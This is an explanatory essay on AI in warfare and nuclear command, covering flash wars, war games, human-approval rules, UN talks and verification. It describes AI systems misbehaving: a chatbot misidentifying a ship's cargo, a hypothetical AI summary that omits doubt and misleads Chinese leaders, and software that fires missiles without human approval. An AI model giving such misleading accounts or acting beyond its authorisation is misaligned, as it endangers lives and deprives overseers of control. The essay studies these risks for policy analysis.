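In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to CNN, which cited four anonymous sources. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot misidentified the material. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence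 report.

TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* explains that military aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the underlying information and realised the report on the cargo was wrong. They caught the error because they went back to the original intelligence instead of rereading the report, and they had time to do so because a ship takes days to cross an ocean. A second reader who saw only the finished report would have had no reason to doubt it, since it looked like any other.

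The boarding was still only narrowly avoided. Nobody has said publicly what made the officials check, or whether any rule required them to. If the original intelligence had been hard to find, the boarding might have gone ahead.

### The case for relying less on people

The *Vincennes* is a strong argument against treating human judgement as the safe alternative to AI, as many people in this debate do. Its crew had better data than they used, and stress made them misread it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Software doesn't panic or get tired, and it can compare every site on a list with its latest satellite image, which a small staff could not do in time.

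After the attack on Minab, Palantir added a tool to Maven that searches the underlying intelligence for reasons to remove a target from the list. A person familiar with the tool told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. If so, AI may be most useful for looking for mistakes in targets that people or other programs have chosen. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which cause some horrific accidents but, in his view, far fewer than human drivers do.

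This is a good argument for automated checks, but a weaker one for removing people. A machine can be more accurate per target and still kill more civilians if it makes many more attacks possible. Suppose a slow process hits 100 targets and gets 2% wrong, which is two mistaken attacks. A faster process that hits 1,000 targets and gets 0.5% wrong makes five mistaken attacks. Lewis also warns that AI that copies the way a military already works can speed up its old errors. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody assesses the results afterwards, whoever made the decision.

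### When approval adds safety

Saltini and Pan propose judging human control the way engineers judge the safety of nuclear power stations, by estimating how often each safeguard fails. Suppose an AI system falsely reports a missile threat once every ten years, and backup software fails to correct one in ten of these errors. If officers then miss one in ten of the remaining errors, a false threat gets past them about once every 1,000 years. If they are so rushed that they miss nine in ten, one gets past them about once every 111 years. Both cases satisfy the rule that a person must be in the loop.

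The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which they don't if the officers and the backup software use the same data. Saltini and Pan accept that human and organisational failures are especially hard to quantify. Even so, a military could learn a lot by planting errors in exercises and counting how many its operators catch under realistic time pressure.

An operator who could not have caught an error adds no safety by approving the attack, but may still be blamed for it. The crew of the first Patriot battery were nearly in that position. At Minab it is harder to say who should have caught the error. Palantir says checking the intelligence was not its job, some staff reportedly thought Maven would check it, and the analyst who noticed the changes had already recorded them.

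If a weapon needs approval to fire, a confused or overloaded operator can prevent an attack just by not answering, but if it fires unless somebody stops it, the same confusion lets the attack go ahead. Stanislav Petrov could not verify the Soviet satellite alarm in 1983, but no missile would launch unless other people acted on his report. A president with two or three minutes to judge an alarm may be no better able to verify it, and is a useful safeguard only if the plan in case of doubt is to wait.

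## What happens when automated forces face each other

A crew can switch off its own weapon if it doubts it, but not the enemy's. If both sides have automated weapons, each side's machines react to the other's, and the fighting may escalate faster than commanders on either side can follow. This is usually called a *flash war*. Defense One (2015) was using the term by April of that year, when it warned that autonomous weapons could interact in a feedback loop.

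Two automated forces can escalate a confrontation even when both work as designed. Suppose one navy programs its drones to approach any ship that points a targeting radar at them, and the other programs its ships to point that radar at any drone that approaches. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they keep the drones moving closer until one side fires. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argues that nobody could test or foresee such an encounter, since neither side would share its software with the other. Singer expects opposing military AIs to meet for the first time in a real crisis.

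### The crash of 6 May 2010

The term comes from the "flash crash" on the American stock market. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of large American companies and worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as others traded more. Other automated traders bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, which added to the volume.

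*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the price of the contracts fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. It concludes that the fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, partly by taking the last good offers before slower traders could. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* notes that human investors also sold and pushed prices down further.

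At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, which the exchange used to work out a new opening price. The price then started to recover and rose 6.4% in 23 minutes. Some shares were still falling, and a few changed hands at absurd prices, but by 3:08 most were back to normal.

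The pause worked because the exchange could impose it on everybody at once. In a war, if only one side stops firing, it may lose its ships. Paul Scharre, who helped popularise the idea of a flash war, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that there is no good way to call a timeout in warfare. Markets also have a natural brake, since low prices attract buyers. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards, but the sinking of a ship cannot be undone.

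Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. A missile can be used only once, whereas a program can buy and sell the same contract repeatedly. Launchers have to move and reload, and long-range missiles take minutes to arrive, however quickly software decides to fire them. Fighting is therefore most likely to move too fast for people to follow where weapons act almost instantly or the two sides are very close together, for example in cyberattacks, jamming, or a clash between ships and drones already within range. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, where operations don't have to wait for supplies.

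### How fast a small clash can grow

Suppose each side answers every hostile act with one that is *k* times as strong. After *n* answers, the intensity of the fighting is

Iₙ = I₀ × kⁿ

where I₀ is the intensity of the first act. If k is 1.2, six answers roughly triple the intensity (1.2⁶ ≈ 3.0). If k is 0.8, six answers cut it to about a quarter (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). So a small difference in the rules decides whether the clash grows or dies out.

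Speed determines whether anyone can change k in time, though it has no effect on k itself. Suppose leaders need 30 minutes to find out what is happening and get new orders to their forces.

| Time between answers | Answers in 30 minutes | Intensity if k = 1.2 | Intensity if k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 1.7 times the start | 0.5 times |
| 5 minutes | 6 | 3 times | 0.26 times |
| 1 minute | 30 | 237 times | About 0.001 times |

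No real clash would become 237 times as intense in half an hour, because the ships would run out of missiles first. But the bottom row shows that fast systems are dangerous only if they tend to escalate. If they tend to de-escalate, the clash ends before leaders hear of it.

Even when neither government is aggressive, k can exceed 1. If both sides order their forces to answer in kind, but their sensors overestimate each attack by 20%, k is 1.2 and both sides believe they are showing restraint. One cautious side can be enough to stop the growth. If one side answers each attack with 1.2 times its intensity and the other with 0.8 times, each pair of answers multiplies the intensity by 0.96, so it slowly falls.

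Even slow automated systems can escalate out of control if nobody is watching. Defense One mentions a price war on Amazon as another feedback loop. In the best-known case, in 2011, one bookseller's program kept pricing a textbook about flies slightly below a rival's copy, while the rival's program kept setting its price about 27% above the first seller's. The price reached more than $23 million. The programs changed their prices only about once a day, so either seller could easily have stepped in.

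### War games with human commanders

RAND tested the idea in a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons, and human players commanded the forces. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. Instead, the fighting escalated until people died, and "it was a different game after that." The machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage.

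Players also raised or lowered their weapons' autonomy to show how determined they were. This is worrying because a government that wants to look tough would hand more control to its machines when the other side's intentions are hardest to read. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

RAND calls the study exploratory. The weapons were imaginary, so the result depends on the organisers' assumptions about how such weapons would behave. The game shows that a flash war is conceivable, but not how likely one is.

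Jacquelyn Schneider's group at Stanford University's Hoover Institution designed the game in which Lamparth and colleagues compared experts with language models. The players' briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), describes the AI weapon at the centre of the crisis, which links the defences of every ship in an American carrier group and can either fire by itself or wait for a person's approval. It is 25% to 30% more effective when it fires by itself. It has passed all its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. The carrier group's commander wants to switch it on because the crews can no longer keep up with the Chinese boats and aircraft around them.

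In autumn 2025 the group ran the game from the Chinese side, with congressional staff and China specialists in Washington playing military leaders. Keating (2026) describes taking part in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. In the scenario, the Chinese system had been 95% accurate in tests. Every team decided that a person must approve each shot, and kept that rule however dangerous the crisis became. The system still malfunctioned and killed Americans. The United States then began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy and came close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan, which left the United States and China on the brink of war.

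The malfunction was scripted, so the game doesn't show that human approval would fail. It is better evidence of what people choose before an accident and how they respond afterwards. Every team chose to keep a person in the loop, which is encouraging, but the players weren't defending a real ship against missiles.

It is also unclear whether people are a calming influence. In December 2023, George Mason University ran a version of the Stanford game to compare human advisers with AI. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* reports that the humans consistently tried to escalate, while the AI played defensively. In other experiments, AI models have often escalated, though this depended on the rules of the game.

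### One crisis, three scenarios

In a story by the American officers Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange after a flash war, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. A hypothetical crisis with more automation can connect drone swarms, hypersonic missiles and AI in nuclear command.

During a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese scout drones approach an American carrier group at 6:00 a.m. A destroyer in automatic mode shoots down two of them because they match the targeting rules its crew has set. The Chinese commander has already authorized 200 attack drones on nearby ships to attack anyone who fires on the scouts. The attack drones take off, divide the targets among themselves and strike. The escorts stop most of them, but a few explode among fuelled aircraft on the carrier's deck. By 6:20 the carrier is burning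 and can't launch aircraft, and 150 sailors are dead.

At 6:40 China launches a communications satellite that it announced weeks earlier. An American satellite detects the rocket's heat, and software classifies the rocket as an attacking missile. At 6:42 the software sends targets to a Dark Eagle battery in the Philippines, which fires two hypersonic missiles without anyone's approval. Ten minutes later they hit the launch site and a nearby base for missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

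Officers at the base report that they don't know what the Americans were aiming at. An AI summary for China's leaders omits this doubt and describes an attack on the country's nuclear forces. At 7:30 the leaders order their mobile nuclear missiles out of their garrisons. American satellites photograph the missile trucks, and an AI system lists preparation for a nuclear strike as the most likely explanation. At 8:15 the president puts American nuclear forces on higher alert.

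| Step | Readiness of the technology | Human decision that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A destroyer fires automatically at the scouts | *Fielded* | The captain chooses a mode in which a person approves each shot |
| 200 drones divide the targets and attack | *Proposed* at this scale; small coordinated groups are *fielded* | The Chinese commander refuses to give standing permission |
| A satellite alarm launches hypersonic missiles | *Simulated only*, though the satellites and missiles are *fielded* | The US government keeps an officer between them, who checks China's launch notice |
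| AI summarises the damage for China's leaders | *Fielded* for American intelligence reports; unknown in Chinese nuclear command | An adviser reads the original reports |
| Mobile nuclear missiles leave their garrisons | *Fielded* | China's leaders telephone Washington first |
| AI interprets the movement for the president | *Proposed* in nuclear decisions | The president asks for other explanations and waits |

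Machines move too fast for people to keep up at only two points, when the drones attack and when the hypersonic missiles launch. Even in those cases, people made the important choices earlier, when they set the rules and gave the permissions. After 6:52 the crisis moves at human speed, and the leaders have over an hour to telephone each other.

The story depends heavily on the automatic missile launch. Without it, an American officer would have to make the same mistake as the software. An officer might make it with a carrier on fire, but one call to somebody who knew about the satellite launch could prevent it.

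### Do leaders set the pace?

Many specialists doubt that machines would far outpace governments. Horowitz (2026) sets out both sides in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Sceptics argue that leaders avoid limiting their own options in a crisis, and that armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control. Nuclear powers have also long planned for the possibility of a quick conventional defeat, so one would not necessarily surprise them.

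The 2026 war with Iran gives the sceptics some support. Singer describes a cycle in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found and destroyed them. One military analysis called it a "90-second war", but the cycle continued for months, so its speed did not make the whole war fast. Singer also finds no link between AI and the decision to start the war. The comparison is limited, however, because Iran could not match American automation and had no nuclear weapons.

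In war games run by CSIS in 2023, experienced players managed a crisis with different levels of military AI. The level had no observable effect on their strategy, which still combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military force. But the games tested how people plan around AI, and a flash war would start within minutes, too quickly for people to plan.

Even without AI, leaders don't always control what their forces do in a crisis. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, American ships dropped depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain couldn't reach Moscow and, by most accounts, came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew this. An automated weapon could also escalate a crisis without leaders knowing, and there might be no officer present to object, as there was on B-59.

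Software can also shorten the time leaders have to decide, even when it makes no decision about war itself. Stephen Herzog, a nuclear arms control specialist, gave Keating a hypothetical example in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, a weapon it does not have. If the launch failed, battle-management software might sensibly reassign the target to a submarine near the Chinese coast. China would then have seconds instead of minutes to judge whether the attack was nuclear.

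Fear of such speed can influence leaders long before a crisis. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make faster but worse decisions. Horowitz warns that governments afraid of losing a conventional war in hours might adopt launch on warning, or let commanders use nuclear weapons without new orders. James Acton told Keating that if better AI let the United States win quickly over Taiwan, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons immediately. In each case leaders still set the pace, but they speed up because they expect the enemy to be fast.

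The sceptics make a convincing case about the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a weaker one about the first minutes of a clash at sea. Horowitz cautions that there isn't yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability. He expects governments to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. If he is right, the pressure to automate will be strongest in countries with small or vulnerable arsenals, especially those that border a nuclear-armed enemy.

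## Promises, rules and technical safeguards

Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons than to accept rules on conventional ones. The nuclear promises are short, and no treaty makes them binding. Most of the safeguards that could stop a mistaken launch are much older than today's AI, and a country can adopt many of them without waiting for its rivals.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

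On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain and France's wording covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes both. In October 2026 the Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari told a United Nations meeting that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan endorsed a declaration with a similar principle at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Counting the American commitment of 2022, at least six of the nine nuclear-armed states have accepted the idea in some form. North Korea's law, by contrast, threatens to retaliate "automatically and immediately".

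The Biden–Xi wording covers only the decision itself, so it would allow an AI system to rank the president's options or summarise the intelligence behind them. The British and French wording does cover information, but it leaves each government to judge which actions are "critical".

Neither formula specifies when the person has to decide. A government that adopted Lowther and McGiffin's American dead hand could say that a human had made the decision when the president approved the list of responses, perhaps years earlier. To close this gap, a promise would have to require a person to decide about each particular alarm after it sounds, and give that person a real chance to refuse.

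### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This wording comes closer to ruling out a dead hand than the Biden–Xi statement. But the resolution isn't legally binding, and it asks governments to report on their safeguards only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

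No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report the reasons several of them gave. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the subject among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan said the resolution did not account for risks outside nuclear command or for differences in how countries run their forces.

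These votes don't mean the governments have abandoned human control. The resolution demands oversight of whole command systems, which is much more than a person making the final decision, and it repeatedly calls for eliminating nuclear weapons. Still, China had much the same complaint as the three Western powers and only abstained.

The United States has hardened its position on military AI in general. It supported a broader resolution in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The 2025 resolution passed anyway and led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare,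 2026) describes them as the first such meeting under United Nations auspices.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The countries that agree most readily on the rule therefore have no nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani think resolution 80/23 was still useful, because it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026 and gave later talks a text to start from.

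### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing when and where to use a weapon that then finds its own targets.

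The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. It also requires realistic testing. A weapon should finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or ask for new instructions. This rule would limit the damage from a swarm that lost contact with its operator.

The directive doesn't require the senior review for weapons like Phalanx, which defend a crewed ship or base under human supervision, or for drones that attack only targets an operator has selected. A launcher that fired hypersonic missiles on a satellite's signal would probably need the review, but the directive doesn't forbid such a launcher, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

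OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in late February 2026 still cited the 2023 version of the directive. The directive is a policy, not a law, so a defence secretary can rewrite it. Under the defence authorisation law for 2024, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any change within 30 days. The law for 2025 adds yearly reports, until 2029, on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. Congress would therefore learn if the Pentagon loosened the rules, but it would have to pass a new law to tighten them.

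The 2025 law states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when forces carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, but it sets no penalty. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and others introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

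### Five days in Geneva

The international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding.

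Most of them had wanted more, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The month before, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains.

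Løvold (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text weakened, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for an organisation that wants a treaty. Early in the week the draft called for countries to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term hardly anybody seemed to understand, and overnight it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. delegates considered a text that dropped the promise of a binding result but kept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

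Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable. After more than ten years of discussion, there is now a deadline and a task, but Russia and the United States can still veto the result.

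Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, without the countries that object, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, though it helped make the weapons disreputable. Five European countries that border Russia have since left it because they fear an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise lose members just when they expected to need the weapons.

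Even a strong instrument would cover only part of the danger described here. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrictions on the rest. Swarms that attack warships and guns that shoot down missiles would mostly fall under the restrictions. The convention deals with conventional weapons, so it doesn't cover nuclear command. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) gives the usual definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can both select and engage targets without human intervention. The owner of a launcher linked to a satellite could argue that it falls outside this definition because planners had selected its targets beforehand.

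### Safeguards and the failures they address

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors of different kinds | A fault or a reflection fools one sensor | Both correctly detect a harmless rocket |
| Two-person rule | One officer is disloyal, unwell or confused | Both officers believe the same false report |
| Launch locks | Somebody tries to fire without an order | The order is genuine but mistaken |
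| Separate nuclear and conventional networks | A fault or attack spreads from one to the other | A rival doesn't know that they are separate |
| Automated firebreaks | Machines escalate faster than people can follow | An enemy learns the limit and exploits it |
| Fail-safe reviews | Designers or users have overlooked a weakness | Somebody changes the system after the review |
| Testing | Software makes mistakes in foreseeable conditions | Real conditions differ from the test |
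| Hotlines and launch notices | One side misreads an accident or an exercise | Nobody answers, or the message goes astray |
| Postures that don't require quick launch | A deadline turns a false alarm into an attack | A leader chooses to use nuclear weapons anyway |

A second person, like a second sensor, is useful only if their mistakes are independent of the first one's. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second centre has to do the same before a missile leaves its silo. This protects against a rogue officer, but it would not protect against an AI summary that misled everybody in both centres. Replacing one officer with software that used the same data as the other would remove much of the benefit.

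Launch locks, which need a code from higher up, only help if the people who run the forces want them to. Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force has denied this. The pressure to put speed before safety would be at least as strong with AI.

Separating nuclear and conventional communications networks would reduce the danger of entanglement. The United States plans new communications satellites for nuclear orders alone, whereas its present ones also serve conventional forces. An enemy could then jam the conventional satellites without appearing to prepare for nuclear war. One objection is that the conventional satellites would become safer to attack, since fear of a nuclear response may now help protect them. Giving up that protection seems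 sensible for a country that can afford spare satellites, because the protection depends on the possibility of a nuclear misunderstanding.

A firebreak is a limit built into the software. For example, a group of armed drones might return fire five times and then stop until a person authorised it to continue. If each response were 1.2 times as strong as the attack before it, stopping after five would limit escalation to about 2.5 times the strength of the first attack. An enemy who knew the limit could attack a sixth time without drawing return fire. Designers could reduce that risk by limiting only retaliation and letting defences keep shooting down incoming weapons.

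In a fail-safe review, people who didn't build a weapons system look for ways it could fire by mistake or without authority. In the early 1990s a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, examined American nuclear safeguards. At that time the crew of a missile submarine could physically launch without a code from outside the submarine, and the navy later added a lock that needed one. In the defence law for 2022, Congress ordered another review of nuclear weapons, command and warning. These reviews have to be repeated if AI is added to the system, because a software update can introduce a new weakness after a review ends.

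It is hard to show by testing that software almost never fails. If a program has a chance *p* of failing each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 tests without a single failure. For one in a million, they need about three million. Testers might run that many tests of warning software on data from ordinary days, which sensors produce constantly, but nobody can run thousands of realistic tests of how it would perform in a nuclear attack.

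Hotlines let leaders ask what happened before they respond. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and since 1988 they have had an agreement to announce long-range ballistic missile launches at least a day ahead. But the Norwegian rocket of 1995 caused an alarm even though Norway had announced the launch. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Hotlines would help most with automated weapons if governments agreed in advance to use them to admit malfunctions. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1971 for accidents with nuclear weapons.

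The measure in the last row of the table does the most to reduce the danger from AI, though it has little to do with AI itself. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum before the December 2026 treaty conference warned that AI could leave decision-makers with less time to defuse a crisis. A government that plans to ride out an attack needs that time less, because it can wait until weapons explode before it responds.

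De-alerting means making weapons physically slower to fire, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. India has promoted a United Nations resolution on the subject since 1998. Critics object that in a crisis each side might race to put its warheads back, which would look like preparation for an attack. Dropping plans to launch on warning of an attack avoids this race, but a rival can't see the change.

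### How could anyone check?

Inspectors under New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, could make up to 18 visits a year and count the warheads on a missile they had chosen. Satellites could count the silos. Neither method works for software. A computer that leaves the decision to a person looks the same as one that makes it alone, and its owner can copy, hide or replace a program within minutes. Reading the code might help, but no government will show a rival the code that runs its nuclear forces, because the rival could use it to plan a cyberattack.

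Cryptography solves a small part of the problem. A *hash* is a short string of characters calculated from a program, and changing one letter of the program changes the hash. A country could give inspectors the hash of an approved program and later let them check that the program had not changed, without revealing how it worked. However, a matching hash would not rule out a second computer connected to the launchers.

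Suppose a country has 100 launch computers and has secretly automated five of them. If inspectors check ten at random and always recognise an automated one, they have a 42% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise an automated computer only one time in five, the chance falls to about 10%. They could repeat the visit, but the country could restore the original software before they arrived.

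The parts of a launch system that people operate by hand may be easier to inspect. A government could show visitors that its launch procedure needs two people with keys, much as museums now show retired missile centres to tourists. Visitors couldn't rule out a hidden wire that bypassed the keys, but many engineers and officers would have to keep it secret, and it would weaken a leader's own control.

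For conventional weapons, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that each weapon keep a sealed record of who ordered an attack and what that person could see. At the time of the attack, the country using the weapon would hand over only a hash, a short code computed from the record. If the country were later accused of letting a machine choose the target, it could release the record, and others could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. The method can't detect a record that was false from the start or a weapon that keeps no record.

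States could also agree on how armed drones behave instead of trying to check their software. A navy can see how close a drone boat comes even if it can't tell whether a human is piloting it. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have suggested an agreement on incidents with autonomous vehicles, modelled on the one that the American and Soviet navies reached in 1972 to stop dangerous manoeuvres at sea. If two fleets agreed to keep their armed drones a fixed distance apart, each could check the other's compliance with radar. This would directly address the opening minutes of a flash war without requiring either side to reveal its code.

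The European Leadership Network, a security research group, proposes that nuclear powers start by halting the riskiest uses of AI until they agree on how to assess the risks. For less dangerous uses, officials would discuss human control while outside experts worked on practical ways to ensure it. The halt would be as hard to verify as any other promise, but the talks could at least clarify what each side means by its terms.

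### The fear of helping a rival

Many governments worry that a rival will break its promise and gain an advantage. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) warns that fear of lagging behind could push the five long-recognised nuclear powers into a race to add AI of unproven reliability to nuclear command. An unverified agreement may even do harm if it makes one side relax while the other cheats.

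How much the difficulty of verification matters depends on what a country would gain by cheating. Secretly letting AI launch nuclear weapons would gain it very little, because the arrangement wouldn't deter anyone who didn't know about it and would expose the country's own leaders to the risk of a software fault. A promise not to do so is therefore fairly believable even without inspectors. Countries have more reason to cheat on autonomous drones, since a force that kept a person in the loop could lose to one that didn't, especially once jamming had cut the radio links. Cheating might also be easy, because a software update might turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one overnight. Verification is hardest for the weapons where countries have the most reason to cheat, which helps to explain why they have made promises about AI in nuclear launch but have no binding rules on autonomous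 weapons.

The objection is much weaker against safeguards that protect the country that adopts them. If the United States puts better locks on its missiles, tests its warning software or keeps a person between its satellites and its launchers, it is less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever China does. This also makes China safer, without making the United States less safe. A president with submarines at sea can also give up launch on warning without relying on a rival's honesty.

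Governments have sometimes gone further without any means of checking each other's compliance. In September 1991, without waiting for a treaty, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert and announced that he would withdraw nuclear weapons from surface ships and destroy those of the ground forces. Mikhail Gorbachev responded about a week later with similar steps, and neither side agreed to inspections. The United States later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises, but by then American surface ships no longer carried nuclear weapons that could be lost, stolen or fired by mistake.
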